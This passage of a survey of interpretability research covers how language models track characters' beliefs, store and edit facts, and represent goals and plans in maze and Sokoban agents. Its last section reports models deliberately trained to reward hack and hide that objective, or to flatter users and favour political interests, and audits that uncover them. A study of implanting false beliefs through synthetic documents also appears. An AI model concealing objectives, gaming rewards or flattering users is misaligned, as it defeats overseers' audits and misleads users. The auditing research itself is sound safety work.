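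A third lookback appears when the story says that Bob can see Carla. Patching the sentence about what he can see changed the model's answers only between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, changing the answers required patching both. The researchers infer that this sentence creates another pointer and address, which the model uses to retrieve what Carla knows. They suspect the lookback fetches Carla's ordering label but could not establish this with only two characters.

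### Tracking a belief without holding it

Characters in these stories may not know what a container holds, but they never have false beliefs about it, so the same lookups could answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The instructions in the prompt also explain when a character forms a belief. The experiments with characters who can't see each other therefore show how the model connects people, containers and drinks, but they show little that is specific to beliefs.

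A better test would be a story in which Carla secretly replaces Bob's beer with water. The model should output both Bob's belief that the bottle contains beer and the fact that it contains water. Prakash and colleagues included characters with false beliefs in a smaller set of experiments on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. They found similar lookbacks in similar layers, although different directions in activation space carried the labels. They call this evidence preliminary because the stories didn't allow them to repeat every experiment.

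Even if we fully understood how a model represents such a story, we would not know what the model itself believes. Bob believes the bottle contains beer, and the claim that it contains water is true only within the story. The model can represent both claims without believing either. This makes truth probes harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that simple probes can read the beliefs of different characters from a model's activations, so a probe that detects "the bottle contains beer" might be reading Bob's belief. As with a user's beliefs, one check is to change the bottle's contents without Bob noticing and see whether the probe's output changes.

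### When is it a model of the world?

A network's activations might contain a description of a situation only because the input already contained it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", set out conditions for ruling this out. Their definition starts with a world $w$, an observation $\alpha(w)$ that becomes the network's input, and the activations $f_1(\alpha(w))$ that the network computes from it. The activations contain a world model if

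$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world and $g$ is a simple way of reading the activations, such as a linear probe. In practice, the two sides need to match only approximately.

The best-known example, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022, is a network trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations, although the network had seen only lists of moves.

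The 2025 paper adds three conditions. First, the world model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could extract it from the input. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly give the present colour of each disc. Maps of real geography are a harder case, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some places. Finding a map inside a language model therefore isn't enough to show that it meets this condition.

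Second, the world model must be emergent, meaning that no equally simple function could recover it from the network's output. This rules out unsurprising cases, such as a network trained to judge whether reviews are positive containing that information. Mess3 does not meet this condition, because its belief states can be recovered from the next-symbol predictions. The process with two random bits meets it, and so does Othello, since many different boards allow the same moves.

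Third, a causal world model must affect the output in the way its content predicts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the neuron at different values. The 2024 work on belief states didn't test this condition. The evidence for it is strongest for the ordering labels in Prakash and colleagues' stories, because changing them redirects the model to a predictable word.

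A structure can meet all three conditions and still explain only part of a network's behaviour. Later studies found that the Othello network also relies on unreliable rules of thumb. Good behaviour also doesn't prove that a world model exists, because a program could track a game of noughts and crosses with a lookup table, much like Block's machine. Li and colleagues expect that a general-purpose system will have at most local world models, which work only in certain contexts.

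Othello also illustrates why separate belief states could be useful. Each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3<sup>64</sup> combinations, or about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Two dimensions per square, or 128 in total, would be enough to represent any one board. Representing the squares separately would lose no information, because the list of moves determines every square exactly.

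### Coherence over time

An ideal observer's probabilities change with each symbol, but the expected change is zero, because an observer who expected a probability to end up at 0.6 should already assign 0.6. In the two-state machine, the probability that the first symbol comes from A starts at 0.5. A "1" has probability 0.55 and would raise it to 0.727, while a "0" has probability 0.45 and would lower it to 0.222. The expected result is therefore 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5.

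Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied this test to language models. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers still in the prompt. Let $\theta_n$ be the probabilities it gives to the options after $n$ answers. If it is coherent, then for every later point $n + k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n$$

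Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Llama 3.1 8B violated the property on a common-sense question, where its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. The drift was much smaller when the prompt began with five answers the model had given independently. Further training to make early predictions match later ones also reduced the drift in both Llama and OLMo 3 7B.

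A stable average is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.1 in the other half, and each run switches to the other value after every answer. The average would stay at 0.5, but anyone who saw a single run could predict the next change.

Coherent probabilities can also be less accurate. On the common-sense questions, Kim and colleagues found that Llama was right 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but only 50 per cent when they averaged a long series of its answers. The probabilities in that series had become fairly stable, but they were further from the truth than Llama's first response. Accuracy returned to 78 per cent when the series started with five independent answers.

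## Where facts learned in training are stored

A model's record of what Bob believes lasts only while it is processing the text about him. Its knowledge that Paris is in France is available in every conversation, so it must come from the weights. In Chalmers's terms, this knowledge would be a stored belief and not just an active one. Can we assign such a belief to a sub-network (some part of the weights)?

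If one part of a network stores a belief, changing that part should affect everything the belief bears on, from answers about geography to advice about currency, and leave the model's other knowledge alone. The rest of the network also shouldn't hold a second copy of the belief. Most early experiments tested only whether changing some weights would change the answer to a direct question.

### Tracing a fact

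*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) first examines activations using causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
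3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the saved activations at one token and one layer, then let the model finish.

The effect of the restored activations $h$ is

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLPs contributed at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

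### Rewriting a fact

Causal tracing shows where information is during a run, but not which weights supplied it. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

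1. It runs the name after 50 random openings and averages the MLP's activations at the last token, which gives the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. It changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

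The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it reduces the damage to other memories.

Suppose the memory has two keys, (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for Big Ben, which return "Seattle" and "London". $C$ has no effect here because the keys are perpendicular and equally common. After the edit, the Space Needle's key returns "Paris" and Big Ben's still returns "London". But a landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to return 0.8 of "Seattle" plus 0.6 of "London", now returns 0.8 of "Paris" plus 0.6 of "London". The more a subject's key resembles the edited one, the more the edit changes what the model recalls about that subject.

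Meng and colleagues tested ROME on a collection of false facts. In GPT-2 XL, it made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, the true answer was more likely in 78.1 per cent of cases before editing and 75.4 per cent after. When they used ordinary training on one layer instead of ROME, that figure fell to 40.4 per cent. After an edit stating that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, so the edit had done more than make it repeat the word "medicine".

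However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would normally revise both.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in roughly the layers where tracing effects were largest, but they compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited with ROME and a related method.

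The correlation between how strongly tracing placed a fact in layer 6 and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, although it should be positive if tracing shows where facts are stored. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

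ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer except the last, so in most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with rephrased prompts, other editing methods, another model and another set of facts. Tracing also helped little when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

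Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit to layer 6 adds 5 to the score for "Paris". The answer changes from "Seattle" to "Paris", but layer 17 may still be adding the same 3 to "Seattle".

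If editing some weights changes the model's answer, we therefore can't infer that those weights store the belief. The edit may have added a new fact that overrides the old one. Erasing a fact has the same problem, because an edit can lower the score for "Seattle" without touching the weights that raise it. As with activations, we would also need evidence of what the edited weights normally do. The backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that many facts have no single location.

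Causal tracing remains a valid way to measure which activations carry information about a fact during a run, but it doesn't identify where an edit will work.

### Splitting the weights into components

Tracing and editing both start from parts that the network's designers chose, such as layers, but what a network learns may not be organized into those parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers might be involved, but a single vector in parameter space, a list with one number for every weight in the network, could still implement this knowledge.

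The aim is to write all the network's weights, $\theta$, as a sum of such vectors:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

There are endless ways to split a network's weights into components. Braun and colleagues choose among them by preferring the shortest description, much as Dennett did for patterns in data. They look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with the network needing as few of them as possible on any one input. A component for "the sky is blue" would be essential when the model uses that fact, but removing it on other inputs wouldn't change the output.

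Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each component contributes to an output. It then runs the network with only the few components that contribute most, and trains them to reproduce the original output. They tested it on toy networks where they knew the right answer. One network compressed 40 inputs into ten numbers and then recovered them, using a separate column of weights for each input. The columns the method found pointed in almost the same directions as the real ones, with an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1, but were about 6 per cent too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, even when the neurons were split across two layers, though some components mixed two functions.

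This method would need a lot of memory for a language model, because each component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller pieces instead. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. For every input, a small trained network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, and trains the pieces so that the network's output stays the same. If $g$ is 0, removing any fraction of the piece should leave the output unchanged. A penalty keeps $g$ as low as possible.

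The random removals matter because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, so they could look unused, but removing only one would change it. The new method counts both as important. On the network with 40 inputs, it recovered the directions perfectly and the sizes to within about 1 per cent. It also corrected a result from the first method, which had split one matrix in the 100-function network into about 100 components, although the matrix seems to work as a single unit.

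### How far decomposition has scaled

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version to all of a language model except its embeddings. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. This version removes pieces at random, and also searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Naming one piece out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a list of 205 takes about 2,700 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the pieces themselves once.

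This description leaves out a lot. With only the important pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal completely changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues add that they want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for it.

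They then edited one piece by hand so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. The edit worked, but conventional training on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between success and side effects. Training on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but did worse on text in general.

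Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split single matrices into pieces in larger models, including Qwen3 8B. They tied each piece to a feature in the activations and trained the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same piece. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time for Qwen, compared with 22 per cent for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues and 20 per cent for guessing. Removing the pieces linked to chosen features was 6.7 to 11.1 times as selective as removing random pieces. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that pieces withstand removal in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results, so there is less reason to think that their pieces work independently.

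Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but for models with billions of weights they reported results only for single matrices. The two papers' case studies involve pronouns, brackets, emoticons, repeated names and the step from "NBC" to news in general. The component for "the sky is blue" is still hypothetical.

### Implanting a belief

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds:

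| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself using methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

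For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of implanting it, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers used the best one. For direct editing, they split the description into sentences and inserted these with AlphaEdit, a more recent method that also treats weights as a memory of keys and values. For the third, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. The researchers then trained the model on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

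A belief should be general, meaning that the model uses it in tasks that don't mention it. One implanted false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the implanted facts in such tasks, but direct editing mostly failed. Some implanted beliefs also affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

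To test robustness, the researchers told models that their recent training included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4 that it was true. Longer reasoning made little difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens in Qwen3 32B. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

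A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. It did so whether the facts were implanted through prompting or through documents, but prompted models often abandoned the fact when challenged. Passing a truth probe is therefore not enough to show that a belief is deep.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test in Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to separate true from false. They tested each probe on a fact it had not seen in training. The probes identified most of the false facts. Among the false facts implanted with documents, the probes missed all the events from after the training data ended and three of the five events from before. But a model can represent a fact differently without disbelieving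 it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe may have detected this difference.

### Implausible facts

Training on documents worked less well for glaring errors. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So the training had not replaced the correct law, and which law the model used depended on the question.

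Most false facts began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The least plausible ones needed more documents, and more varied ones. Belief in one egregious fact fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 but kept the amount of training the same. The probability the model had given to the false answer beforehand explained around 60 per cent of the variation on most measures. Many events from after the model's training data ended were already plausible to the unaltered model, so success with those facts is weaker evidence of a change in belief.

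### Changing an answer or changing a belief

The comparison puts direct editing at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit replaces one short phrase with another, while Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories. Giving AlphaEdit more rephrasings of each claim didn't reliably help. But a single association also leaves out most of a belief's consequences, such as which currency to take to Paris.

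Slocum and colleagues also found a gap between direct answers and consequences when they varied only the training text. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked about the fact directly, but much worse when asked about its indirect consequences, so a test that used only direct questions would have missed the difference.

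A belief that spreads doesn't seem to require a complicated change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues usually trained rank-64 adapters, which are small additions to the weight matrices. Rank-one adapters, which have the same mathematical form as a ROME edit, worked much worse at first but implanted strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. This result doesn't show where the belief is stored, because such adapters usually change many matrices, while ROME changes only one.

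Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying decomposition to the difference between a model's weights before and after further training. The cake model would be a good test, because we know which belief the training added. If one component stores that belief, removing it should restore 350°F in the recipes, the oven code and the safety advice together, without affecting the facts the model learned about bread. If restoring 350°F in each task required removing a different component, no single part of the weights would store the belief, even though it guides the model's behaviour in many tasks.

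## Locating goals and plans

How a model acts on a belief, such as the belief that people bake cakes at 450°F, depends on its goals. A goal is a state that combines with a system's beliefs to select actions that would bring about a particular outcome if those beliefs were true. If researchers could find the part of a network that implements its goal, they might be able to predict what the network would do in untested situations.

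### Goals, locations, plans and next moves

Suppose a hungry mouse is in a maze that contains cheese and water. Its goal is to eat the cheese, but three other states would also help us predict where it goes. It has a belief about where the cheese is, which a thirsty mouse could share. It may have a plan, a sequence of future moves such as left, up, up. Its brain may also contain a prediction of its own next move, left. The table shows how the four states should respond to changes that the mouse notices.

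| Change | Goal | Location of cheese | Plan | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the route | same | same | different | may differ |
| Someone moves the cheese | same | different | different | may differ |
| The mouse becomes thirsty instead of hungry | different | same | different | may differ |

Suppose we edit something in the mouse's brain, and it walks to the water. We might have changed any of the four states. To find out which, we can make the same edit in other mazes and from other starting points. If we changed the plan, the mouse will make the same moves even where they lead into a wall. If we made it represent the cheese as being where the water was, it will go to that spot even after we move the water. If we changed its goal, it will go round obstacles to reach the water wherever we put it, and it will still know where the cheese is. The best evidence that we have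 found a goal is therefore that changing it redirects behaviour across many situations while beliefs stay fixed.

The same distinctions apply to text. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet by its model Claude, in which the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". If Claude settles on "rabbit" before it starts the second line, it has a plan for the line. But we can't tell from the plan whether Claude's goal is to please the user, to write a good poem or something else.

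### Measuring goal-directed behaviour

On Dennett's view, we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this as how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it maximises some utility (a score for each outcome) than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse could want the cheese and still make mistakes, so the measure considers every level of competence:

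$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

This is the probability of choosing $d$ in situation $s$. If $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the mouse gets closer to always choosing the best option. For each level of success, the formula gives the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse. With $n$ options, the score for a single decision is

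$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

averaged over the mouse's actual choices. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value of $\beta$ is log 2, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum. So does one that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

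When a system's goal is unknown, one can search for the utility that best predicts its choices. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true utility fell, because reaching a bigger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the utility found by the search stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

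The measure depends only on choices, so it can't distinguish a network that plans its route from one that has memorised the best move for every square. It also can't always separate a goal from a means to it. Suppose a mouse can influence whether it gets cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the mouse must appear at least as goal-directed towards the lever as towards the cheese.

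The score also depends on the choice of outcomes. With a flexible enough utility, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The score covers only the situations tested. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to reach the corner.

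### A maze network with two goals

This last problem arose in a real network with 3.5 million weights, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes diverge, they correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the outcome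 after they accounted for path length, so the network's choice seemed to depend partly on how close the cheese was visually.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. Eleven of them were most active where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a maze with cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11 per cent.

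Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value could also redirect the network. It often moved to the corresponding part of the maze, though not to every location. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Most of these results fit the second row of the table. The network acted as if someone had moved the cheese, which suggests that the edits changed a represented location and left the goal of reaching cheese intact. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing a goal when they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, which made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. But this often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. To show that they had removed the goal, they would need an edit that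 made the network ignore the cheese while still representing where it was.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have had more success locating plans, especially in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with 1.29 million weights. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps a memory between moves. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its activations, and if editing those activations changes the actions accordingly.

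A linear probe predicted the directions in which boxes would move with over 90 per cent accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to change the probe's output changed the agent's action as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when an edit had to work for only one of the alternative directions that didn't obviously ruin the level. A probe that predicted which target the agent would fill next was less accurate, and edits based on it worked only 4.6 per cent of the time on average.

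When the researchers forced the network into a bad plan and then stopped intervening, it usually made a better plan and followed it. This is what we would expect if they had changed the plan but not the goal. They suggest another possible explanation, that the old plan remained in the activations for other squares because they had edited only one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that altering such plans steers a Sokoban agent.

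The agents in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* learned to plan even though they had no built-in model of the game.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then found a simpler way to read the plan. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, the activations represent future moves. For example, a high activation for a square in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down when the agent pushes it. Separate long-term channels store later moves, so the network can plan to push one box to the right across a square and then another box down through it.

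When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by only 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. Edits to the channels for box movements produced an intended alternative action 86.3 per cent of the time. Edits to the channels that represent only the next action did so 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of the time. Yet these channels reveal the least about what the agent is trying to achieve, so a high success rate for an intervention doesn't mean that researchers have found a goal.

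The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

1. Some kernels start short paths next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
2. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove it.
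4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other.

When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step, two equally good paths both stayed active. When they strengthened the second step by multiplying the relevant weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They found similar kernels in four other trained networks.

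Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They compare the activations in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is. In 2024, they had failed to find any representation of a plan's value. The newer account explains how the network chooses between paths, but the values it identifies differ from the reward used in training, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The activations don't record a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path, but only because that path connects to its target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one.

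We still don't know what to edit to give this network a different goal. A few channels represent where the targets are, but changing those would be like moving the targets. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be in the kernels that start paths at targets and extend them backwards. Training never required the network to pursue any other goal, so no activation had to record which goal it has.

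### Beliefs and moves in a language model

A language model can receive a different goal in every prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach the goal square, one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. But when the grid contained a useless key, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

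Researchers trained probes on a model's activations to reconstruct the grid it was navigating. One probe, a small neural network, correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares, and its guesses for the agent and the goal square were less than two steps off on average. Of the model's mistaken moves on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. This could mean that the model was pursuing its goal with false beliefs about the grid. However, its moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall, so the probe probably introduced some of the errors in the reconstruction.

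Another probe was used to look for the model's plan in its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned about the grid, compared with 41.5 per cent before. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3 per cent of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time.

To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, the researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal square was in a different place. Patching one layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 runs, whereas patching all the layers always changed it. In 144 control runs where the best move should have stayed the same, the chosen move didn't change. The single-layer result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, which may be spread across layers.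 Even a successful patch would have changed only the model's representation of where the agent or the goal square was, and left its goal of reaching that square unchanged.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate the same model's beliefs from its preferences. They used probes to estimate $q(s)$, the probability it gave to each possible state of the grid, and used its choices to estimate $g$, the value it placed on each state. If $s_a$ is the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

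$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(s_a)]$$

The gap is the expected value the model loses by its choice of action, calculated from its own probabilities and values. Suppose the model assigns an 80 per cent probability to the key being on the left and 20 per cent to it being on the right, and reaching the key has a value of 1. Going left is then worth 0.8 and going right 0.2, so if the model goes right, the gap is 0.6.

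Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the probes' estimates of the state of the grid became less certain. But the estimated values are a weak guide to the model's goals, because they predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, when guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent.

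The researchers also tried to control the model's choices. Steering its activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Swapping all the activations at one layer for up to 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence in its eventual move had been below 70 per cent. If its confidence had been at least 95 per cent, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. These edits specify a move, so they show how the model reaches a decision but don't identify its goal.

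### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training awards them. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them detected it. This result is evidence that the model had a goal, but it doesn't show where in the network the goal is located, because a team can work out what a model is trying to do without finding the part responsible.

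Two of the tools from that study don't use activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue plain text without the usual chat format. Both can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared these and other tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which generated many texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

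Tools that used the model's activations did less well overall, but sometimes helped. In one set-up, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to AI governance and then asked about AI policy. Other tools did better still, including one that describes activations in words (14 runs) and one that forces the model to begin its answer in various ways (15 runs). Steering models towards honesty made the agent less successful, partly because the models confessed to problems they didn't have.

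The agent used the autoencoder's features to decide what to ask about, and the model's answers then revealed the bias. Nobody tested whether changing those features would remove the bias across different conversations, so the features may represent only the topic of regulation. Several of the 14 behaviours are also closer to habits than goals. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on.

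The researchers had implanted all these behaviours with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly warns that success in such tests may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### Why goals are harder to find

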